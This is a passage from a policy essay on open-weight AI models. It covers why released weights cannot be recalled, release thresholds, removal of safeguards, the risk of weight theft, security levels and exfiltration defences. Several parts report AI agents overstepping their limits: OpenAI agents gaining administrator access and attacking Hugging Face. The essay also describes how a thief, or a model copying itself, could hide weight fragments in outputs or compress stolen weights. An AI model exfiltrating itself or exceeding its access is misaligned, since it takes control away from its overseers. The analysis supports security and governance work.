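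The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall for AI systems, which are products built with models, but not for models, so it is unclear what recalling a model would mean. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. Returning weights would achieve nothing, because the holder can keep a copy. The provider can disable a model only on machines it controls. Because the definition refers to the aim of a measure, a provider could arguably comply by deleting its download page and writing to the customers it knows about, even if thousands of copies remained in use.

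Withdrawal is better suited to released weights. The Act defines it as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The provider would stop distributing the model, and hosting sites that wanted to stay on good terms with the Commission would probably remove other people's copies. Casual users would then find the model harder to get, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

A recall would also affect professional users in the EU. A bank or hospital would probably stop using a recalled model even if no inspector visited, because it would not want to justify using the model after an accident. But the definition of recall applies to systems supplied to "deployers", and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The Commission also can't do much about users outside the EU. It may have more than one provider to pursue, because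 the EU's code of practice treats someone who changes a model significantly enough as the provider of the new version, as Tse and colleagues explain. Some of those people publish under pseudonyms.

The Commission could therefore do much more about accidents in lawful products than about deliberate misuse. A US regulator would face similar limits. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that the Federal Trade Commission intended to force some companies to delete models trained on improper data. At the time, nobody knew how the agency would treat a company that had already released such a model under an open licence. The company could delete its own files, but a deletion order would not bind the people who had downloaded them.

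### How long the effects last

The danger from released weights can fade even if the weights remain available forever. The effects of a release depend on who can run the model, how quickly it becomes outdated and what people could already do without it.

GLM-5.3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fill 19 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Quantizing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 380 gigabytes, which fits on a machine with eight such chips. Few people own such a machine, but anyone could rent one for $16 an hour at the price assumed earlier of $2 per chip per hour. A small company or a criminal gang could therefore afford to run the model, at least for short periods, though it takes some skill.

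Tse and colleagues think that the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest models keep the risk concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also explain that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. Chips also get cheaper every year while the released weights stay the same, so more people become able to run and fine-tune the model.

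Most models quickly become outdated as products because users move to better ones. Misuse may not decline as fast. An old model that can find flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws, but it can still find flaws in hospital equipment that nobody updates. Knowledge of how to make a poison doesn't become outdated at all. People can also make an old model more capable by fine-tuning it with newer methods or connecting it to better tools, so a test at release may underestimate what the model can do two years later.

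### How much a release adds

A release matters less if people can already get something similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the gap as "only several months". Earlier in the year, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year, and Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months. These estimates use different data and methods, so comparing them does not show how fast the gap is closing, but every estimated gap is short compared with how long weights remain available.

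If the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months, publishing a model as good as the best closed one gives the public its abilities about four months early. Publishing a model that only equals the best open one adds very little. The average lag can mislead in a particular case, because benchmarks mix many skills and an open model may be years ahead of other models in one of them. The lag also stays short only because developers keep publishing weights.

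Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI measured how much the model would add to the dangerous capabilities already available. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used hacking puzzles. OpenAI then compared the altered model with other open and closed models. This test is more realistic than asking the original model dangerous questions, because someone who downloads the weights can alter them in the same way.

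Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, o3, on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open models, including versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. According to Bengio and colleagues, it also reported that the altered versions did not reach the level it classifies as high capability. Two other accounts each give part of OpenAI's conclusion. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that OpenAI found gpt-oss no more dangerous than existing models, while Zhang writes that OpenAI thought the release could add new biological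 capabilities.

OpenAI's tests were a serious attempt to find the worst case, and the company delayed the release to run more. But it chose the tests and the threshold itself and could use only the fine-tuning methods available in 2025. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Petropoulos and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

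Measuring only the risk each release adds can also miss a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 5 per cent over what was already available, the risk after the tenth is 63 per cent higher than before the first, though none of the ten would look important on its own. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically check whether the combined trend calls for a different threshold.

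### Why precautions have to come first

Nobody can ban users of open weights, and those users can leave out a provider's classifiers, so only the precautions built into the weights remain.

The safeguards trained into open models are usually easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing power. The practice is common. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a word for models altered to stop them refusing requests, though some of those models are small or duplicates of others. Open models have already caused serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

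Developers can try to make such alterations harder. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate attacks and adjust the weights so that a little fine-tuning no longer removes the safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to increase the amount needed. Researchers are also trying to train selected abilities into separate parts of a network, so that a developer could leave those parts out of the published file. According to Tse and colleagues, this has worked only on a small scale so far.

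#### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before the model learns it is more durable than unlearning, which mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights. If a model has never seen the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model from the beginning.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment called *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, withstanding over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. They also performed as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

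However, 300 million tokens is a small amount of training. It would take one modern chip about nine hours, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token. The experiment is good evidence that filtering protects a small model against attacks that use little compute, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government laboratory attacked a model a hundred times larger.

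Casper and colleagues report that filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. OpenAI found a version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for niche topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests.

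Cybersecurity knowledge is particularly difficult to filter out of training data because defenders and attackers use much of the same knowledge. Filtering documents would also have done little to prevent the abilities that surprised Z.ai in GLM-5.3, because the model developed them through practice in post-training. To prevent such abilities, the developer would have to restrict that practice and accept a model that is worse at ordinary security work.

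The decision to filter also has to come early. Pre-training may begin many months before a release, and a developer that finds at the end that its filter failed may have to start again. A company that expects to publish a model's weights therefore needs to plan the filtering before it knows what the model will be able to do.

#### Staged access

Staged access lets a developer learn from use while it can still decide not to publish the weights. If early users reach the model only through an API with classifiers, they are testing a safer product than the one attackers will download, so some testers need permission to fine-tune the model and try to remove its safeguards. The developer must also be willing to cancel the release, which is harder if it has already promised to publish, as Z.ai had with GLM-5.3.

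Giving the files to a limited group of approved users is riskier. Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads among the possible stages of release, and this approach does preserve many of the benefits for research. But Meta distributed LLaMA this way in 2023 and lost control of the weights in about a week. A developer that wants to be able to stop a release should have testers, including those who fine-tune the model, work on the developer's own machines.

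### Risk thresholds for a model that nobody can recall

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts an earlier framework for closed and open models, in which many measures depend on the developer keeping control. Its main change is to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

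Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's API safeguards stop 90 per cent of serious attempts at misuse. If the developer releases the model's weights and users remove those safeguards, ten times as many attempts will succeed, even if no new people try. To keep the harm at the same level, the developer could release only a model with a tenth of the underlying danger. In practice more people would try, so the danger threshold for releasing weights should be lower still.

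Under the framework, developers should consider four things together. The first is the deployment environment, which for open weights could be almost anywhere. The second is the range of people who might misuse the model, from ordinary users to organisations with as many resources as the developer. The third is capability, judged by what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by altering it. The fourth is *societal resilience*, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three exceed what society can absorb.

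Developers then place the model in one of three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model's risks are tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer considers whether to publish. Developers must hold back a red model until they have reassessed it. The provider of a closed yellow model could check customers' identities and restrict what the API accepts. These measures no longer work once the weights are public, so a yellow model has to stay partly closed.

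If a published model turns out to be red, the developer has no measures left to take, so the framework can only recommend measures for others. Hosting sites can remove copies, software companies can fix the flaws the model exploits, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check their customers more carefully. These measures can prevent harm, but they require time and money from many people, most of whom had no part in the decision to publish.

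The lower threshold follows from the same reasoning as option value, but the framework gives no number for it and relies on "holistic judgment" instead. Two developers could follow the framework carefully and still place the same model in different zones, and competition gives both a reason to choose the green zone.

Societal resilience is especially hard to apply to open weights. Under the framework, a model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only for the countries that are ready. A cautious developer would have to judge the model by the least prepared society that its users could harm, which might rule out many models that would be safe in most places.

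The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. The attack on Hugging Face suggests one way it could. OpenAI shut down the models responsible, but if agents based on an open model launched a similar attack from rented machines, the developer could not stop them. Investigators would have to find the machines before they could stop the agents.

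### The case for permanence

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from the people who build on it. Customers lost Claude Fable 5 because of export controls, and users attached to GPT-4o lost it because OpenAI retired it. Someone with a downloaded model and a machine to run it on could not have lost it in either way, though they would have had to maintain it themselves. Published weights can also outlast the company that made them, whereas Anthropic's promise to preserve its models can last only as long as Anthropic does.

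Released weights also let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model ten years later, whereas a provider may change or remove a model in its API within months. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims without its permission.

Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack in July 2026. It turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its logs, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face says that analysing the logs with AI took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

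This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can block. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model's weights, because a provider could instead approve security teams in advance or let them run a closed model on their own machines. Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But a small organisation may not be approved in advance, and it can't apply in the middle of an attack.

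Soon after the incident, on 24 July, companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind it, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and prevent a few providers from controlling an important technology. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but say that prohibiting them is not the right response.

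Many of the signatories, including companies that sell chips or host models for others, have a commercial interest in open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed within days. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Who is right may depend, as with published methods, on whether defenders can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

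The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act as their capabilities grew. This approach would work better for a product that a regulator can take off the market than for open weights, which cannot be recalled. Once there was evidence that a model had caused serious harm, the government could act only on later releases. The harm from a restriction would also be hard to reverse, since developers and their customers may move to models from other countries and not return.

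Permanence matters more for some of these benefits than others. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines could manage with a copy of the weights that expires. A country that fears another government will cut off its access needs a copy that nobody can revoke. A promise of continued API access would not reassure it, because the provider could break the promise or a government could force the provider to break it.

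A developer could provide much of this security by publishing weights later. If it waited until open models of similar ability were already common, the release would add little risk, and researchers and users would still get a permanent copy. Until then, they would have to use an older model, which might not be good enough for a team defending against the newest attacks. This approach also depends on other developers, because if all of them waited for someone else to publish first, none would publish.

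## Whether creating a capable model is already an irreversible step

A developer that never publishes a model's weights can still lose control of them, because an intruder or an employee may copy the files. One could therefore argue that the irreversible decision comes well before release, when the developer creates the model:

1. Anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place.
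2. While the weights exist, there is some chance that someone will steal them.
3. Present security may not stop the strongest attackers.
4. Nobody can recover a stolen copy.
5. A developer that creates a capable model therefore accepts some chance of losing control of it permanently.

### Copying, and how the risk grows

Copying weights is as easy as copying any other large file, but a copy stolen without the decryption key would be useless if hardware kept the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run the model.

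This protection is still mostly a plan. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field most needs to do. Hardware that shields weights and other components while a model runs ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights ranked eighth.

No organisation can rule out theft completely, so the useful question is how large the risk is. It grows with time. If h is the chance of a theft in any one month and n is the number of months, the chance of at least one theft is:

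1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

As an invented example, if the chance of theft were 1 per cent each month, it would be 6 per cent over six months, 21 per cent over two years and 45 per cent over five years. If the monthly chance were 0.1 per cent, the chance over two years would be 2.4 per cent.

The formula simplifies by treating every month alike. An intruder who is inside a network in May is probably still there in June, while over time a company may improve its defences and thieves may lose interest in an outdated model. The formula also covers only one company. If five companies held equally dangerous models, each with the same 1 per cent monthly risk of theft, the chance that thieves would get at least one model within two years would be 70 per cent.

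### Five levels of security

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for AI developers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises each level by the attackers it could stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
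| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or look for any easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others. It requires only that someone could plausibly claim the defences would work.

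According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others have made no public commitment. SL3 does not cover attacks by the strongest state agencies, so even a company that fully kept its promise might not stop them from stealing its weights. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, Hayes quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as saying, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments."

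Some OpenAI employees had similar worries for years. Citing five unnamed people, NDTV reports that staff warned management that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The complaints concern research secrets more than weights, which companies usually guard more closely.

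### What SL5 would require

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a company would have to build to reach the highest security level. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. The document is an early draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

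Under the draft, a company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in even more isolated areas called *weight enclaves*, each inside a single facility. Machines there run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave should keep the weights in even if other defences fail. Staff must use encrypted disks to move anything that exceeds this limit.

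The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets. They have shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop one person from following another through. Two people must authorise any critical operation involving a protected model, and the company vets and monitors employees more closely the more access they have. The draft also covers research notes, software and model outputs, because a rival could use these to build a comparable model without stealing the weights.

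Several of these measures take years. A company has to design a secure building before construction starts, and chip makers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. A developer that wants stronger protection has to persuade the manufacturer while it is still designing the next chip.

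The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, with companies able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Task Force may miss this target. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect harmful material that an attacker has planted in training data. The limit on outgoing data might also prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centres, as some now do.

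The draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If both timetables hold, the model could exist before the defences do.

### What is publicly known about thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The 2023 LLaMA leak was different because Meta had given those weights to outside researchers. Reuters still described the known cases as few on 30 September 2026.

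A possible case emerged that autumn at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for over 10,000 business customers. Intruders got in twice in October, first with the company's internal credentials and later through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. In November, Fireworks disclosed that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

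Neither account establishes that the intruders left with a working model. Fireworks serves open-weight models to some of its customers, so the unfinished ones may have been modified versions of models that anyone can download. The intruders also seem to have wanted paid access to models rather than the model files. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen this produce over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Criminals who can sell access to someone else's model have little reason to steal a huge file and rent the chips to run it.

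The known 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic reached offices and business software. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) recounts how three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in less than 72 hours in July, spending under $3,000 on AI tools. In October the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic. Its human researchers had failed after a few days of trying, but its AI agents got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic says that they did not reach weights or source code, and that it cut off their access the same day.

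Also in October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI has no indication that he gained illicit access to weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*.

Infobae concludes that AI companies protect their models closely but run the rest of the business on the same software as any ordinary company. The three cases are good evidence that the business software is vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the models are secure. Hacktron received a reward for reporting what it found, and Cathedral, which also reported its findings to Anthropic, says it kept its access to a minimum. A hostile group that got as far might have tried to go further.

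### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A company may never notice that its model's weights have been copied, because it still has the originals. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though the agents were running on its machines. A foreign intelligence agency copying weights would take more care to hide than those agents did.

A company that does discover a theft has reasons to keep quiet, since the news could alarm customers and investors. It also has no well-established channel for reporting the theft confidentially. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked improved sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance, after a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by other states.

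Security consultants tend to assume that most spies go undetected. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* quotes Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies: "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He was talking about espionage in general, and his firm sells protection against it, so the number is a guess. But the effect of a modest amount of hidden theft is easy to calculate.

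Suppose five companies had each held valuable models for three years, or 180 company-months in total, and the public knew of no theft. If each company faced a 1 per cent risk of theft per month and every theft became public, the chance of no known theft would be 16 per cent. If only one theft in five became public, the chance would be 70 per cent. The absence of known thefts would therefore be compatible with a monthly risk of 1 per cent, but would make a risk of 5 per cent hard to believe unless most thefts stay hidden.

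The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. If criminals stole a leading model and sold or posted it, copies would probably surface, as they did within days of the LLaMA leak. A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reasons not to share it.

### Slowing a theft down

A thief who steals a model's weights over a network has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing. Developers can make this harder by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights each day. The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the model divided by the daily limit. A 1-terabyte model would take at least 1,000 days to steal at 1 gigabyte a day, or 10 days at 100 gigabytes a day.

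A limit gives the developer's staff more time to discover the theft, but does not stop it. If they had a 2 per cent chance of noticing each day, they would have an 18 per cent chance of catching a 10-day theft and would almost certainly catch one that took 1,000 days.

The limit must also be high enough for the model's legitimate output. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, about 5,000 words or 30 kilobytes. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would serve about 33,000 such users, more than the staff of any AI start-up. A public service with 100 million users would send out 3,000 gigabytes a day, three times the size of the model, even without images or sound. It is therefore much easier to protect a model with such a limit before it has an API.

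#### Compression

Compressing the weights shortens the transfer. Developers already compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress a stolen model further, because it does not have to run efficiently while compressed. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its original size. After they restored it with some further training, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6 per cent.

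A defender who plans for this has to divide the transfer times by 16, so the 1,000 days become 63 and the 10 days become 15 hours. If the staff had a 2 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, they would have a 72 per cent chance of catching the 63-day transfer and about a 1 per cent chance of catching the 15-hour one.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models might compress further, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more. Their evidence is that the compressed weights of one 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals. They did not show that a model compressed this much would work as well after repair. The factor of 16 is therefore better supported, but only for a small model.

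They also tested ways to protect weights and found a *forensic watermark* most promising. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It is cheap and might deter a company that wants to sell services based on the model. But it cannot help the owner get the copy back, and if the thief uses the model in secret, the owner may never be able to check for the pattern.

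#### Checking what the model sends out

An intruder who controls a company's servers could also hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look normal. Rinberg and colleagues propose limiting this by checking the answers on a separate, trusted machine. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so the trusted machine can use the same seed, model and prompt to check which tokens an uncompromised server would have chosen. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes make more than one token plausible, and an intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in the choice among those tokens.

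The researchers tested this check on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data could still carry hidden information, and the check wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of honest output. The researchers estimate that covertly stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

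Compression would cancel much of this gain. If a thief could also shrink the model by a factor of 16, the 200 days would fall to about 12, assuming both results hold for a model of that size. Even so, 12 days is far longer than the hour and a half the thief would need without the check.

Rinberg and colleagues note that a slow enough theft may not be worth finishing, because the model will have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Open models are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who needed 200 days would probably end up with a model not much better than what anyone could download by then.

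Neither method stops an employee who walks out with a disk, which is why the SL5 draft has so many rules about staff and physical access. Both methods are also of limited use against a model that tries to steal its own weights. The output check assumes that the model can be trusted but the server cannot, so it would miss a model that had learned to reveal its weights. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's internal models gained administrator access to the company's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider and expect many of the same defences to work against it, but they leave measures designed for this threat to later versions.

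### What a thief would have

If part of a model is worth far less than all of it, as Brown and colleagues assume, a defender who interrupts a theft may prevent most of the damage. Once the thief has a complete copy, the owner is in the same position as a developer that has published its weights. The police might seize the thief's computer, but they could not show that it held the only stolen copy.

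The consequences of a theft still depend on the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen closed weights to those of open weights and adds that the stolen weights might come without any mitigations. A developer that plans to publish weights can filter dangerous material out of the training data, whereas one that expects to keep its model on its own servers may rely on classifiers that a thief would not have to use. Closed models are also more capable on average than open ones.

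On the other hand, a stolen model may reach only one new user. An intelligence agency would probably not share it, while a criminal who wanted attention might post it online within a day. The owner could not undo either theft, but only the second would make the model available to everyone. Estimating how much harm might follow from creating a model therefore requires guessing who is most likely to steal it. State agencies are the most capable of stealing a model and the most likely to keep it secret, although someone else could later steal it from them.

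### How far the objections go

The simplest objection is that a risk of an irreversible loss is not the same as the loss. This is correct and limits what the argument can prove. In the invented release decision discussed earlier, the model had a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and the harm was 30, so publishing it carried an expected loss of 6. If the developer instead kept the model private, with a 1 per cent risk of theft each month, the chance of theft over two years would be about 21 per cent. Assuming a thief would do as much damage as the public, the expected loss would be about 1.3 over two years, or about 0.35 over six months.

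Creating a model is therefore a much smaller commitment than publishing it. But a 21 per cent chance of theft would still be unacceptable for a model that could help someone kill millions of people. The risk of theft matters little for a model that is no more dangerous than those people can already download, because a thief would gain almost nothing.

A developer can also delete a model that nobody has stolen. In the example, deleting it after 6 months would limit the chance of theft to 6 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if the developer kept it for 24 months. Deletion prevents later theft but does not undo an earlier one, which the developer may never have noticed.

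Developers seldom delete capable models because they are so valuable. OpenAI encrypted the prototype from the Hugging Face attack and reportedly kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has promised to preserve its released models. The option to delete a model is therefore a weak reply to the argument that creating it is irreversible, unless the developer has committed in advance to deleting it.

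Storing a model offline would reduce the risk nearly as much as deleting it. Suppose the monthly risk is 1 per cent while a model is in use and 0.05 per cent once the only copies are encrypted and locked away. A developer that used the model for 6 months and then stored it for 18 would face a total risk of about 7 per cent, slightly more than if it had deleted the model. The weights would remain available for research, and the developer would keep any promise to preserve them.

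#### If others would build it anyway

A more serious objection is that someone else will soon create a similar model, whether or not this developer does. Theft would then only give the thief such a model sooner. The rapid progress of Chinese developers supports this view. In July 2026, Transformer's newsletter *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as still behind the leading American models but good enough to suggest that China might be catching up.

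How much time a theft would save depends on what the thief lacks. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. Stolen weights might save such a company years by letting it skip the training it lacks the chips for, but it would still need chips to run the model. Even with the same model, DeepSeek could not have matched the effective computing power OpenAI planned to use for its automated research "intern", which the newsletter puts at about eight times DeepSeek's total.

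The first success may also change how other developers behave, whereas the objection depends on their behaviour being fixed. Rivals who see that a model can do something new have more reason to try it themselves, as DeepSeek may have done after OpenAI announced o1. Creating a model can therefore help bring about the competing models that supposedly made creating it harmless.

Rivals learn this from the announcement, not from the model's existence, so a developer could build a model and tell nobody. Few do so for long, because they need customers and investors, and secrets leak. According to Lebanon24, Joshua Saxe, a former OpenAI researcher, says that internal conversations like those Cathedral reached at Anthropic can reveal how a company trains its models, even if the intruders never get the weights. If a developer deletes the weights, its engineers still know how they made them, and anyone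 who read their messages may know too.

### Security before training

If the theft of a model can't be undone, a developer has good reason to install its defences before there is anything to steal. Checkpoints from late in a training run need protection because they may already be almost as capable as the finished model. The base model needs it too, because a thief with enough skill could make it much more capable through post-training. Z.ai used post-training alone to turn the base model of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is far better at hacking.

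In the invented example, a developer that trained a dangerous model now and took two years to build strong defences would face a 21 per cent chance of theft before they were ready. If it had prepared the buildings and chips in advance, as the SL5 Task Force recommends, and needed only six months to activate the rest, the chance would be 6 per cent. If it started that six-month activation early enough to finish before the model became dangerous, it would avoid that 6 per cent risk.

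To have strong security in place before a model becomes dangerous, a developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do. Developers are not very good at this, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3's cyber capability. A rule that required stronger security only after tests had found a dangerous capability would therefore take effect too late. The rule would have to cover any model that could plausibly reach that level, and it would sometimes impose expensive precautions on models that turned out to be harmless.

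Delaying training until the defences are ready also does harm. If the risk of theft is 1 per cent a month, a month's delay that removes a month of exposure is worthwhile only if a theft would do over 100 times as much harm as the delay. That is unlikely for a model that writes slightly better advertisements, but plausible for one that could design biological weapons or give a hostile government a large military advantage. People who agree about the risk of theft may therefore still disagree about whether security must come first, because they disagree about how dangerous the next model will be.

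A strict requirement for SL5 would probably halt the training of the most capable models for more than a year, because even the Task Force aims to reach it only in 2028 or 2029. A more practical requirement would match the security level to the danger of the model. Limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a smaller number of copies all take little time to set up. A developer could have these in place before its next training run and start at once on the buildings and chips it may need in two years. If the models turned out to be less dangerous than it feared, it could relax the controls but would not recover what it had spent on construction.

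Competition makes even this difficult. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as NDTV reports. A company that delays training to build better defences loses part of its lead, and thieves can still target a similar model at a rival with weaker security. The public benefits much more if every leading developer has to meet the same standard and an outside body checks that they do.

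The auditing methods for such checks are still under development, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked them seventh in importance. Several of the people who wrote the agenda work for companies that would profit from more security testing. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to consider it. Governments would have to help in any case, because they know more than companies do about how foreign agencies operate, and because under the SL5 draft a private company may not be able to vet its own staff well enough to keep those agencies out.
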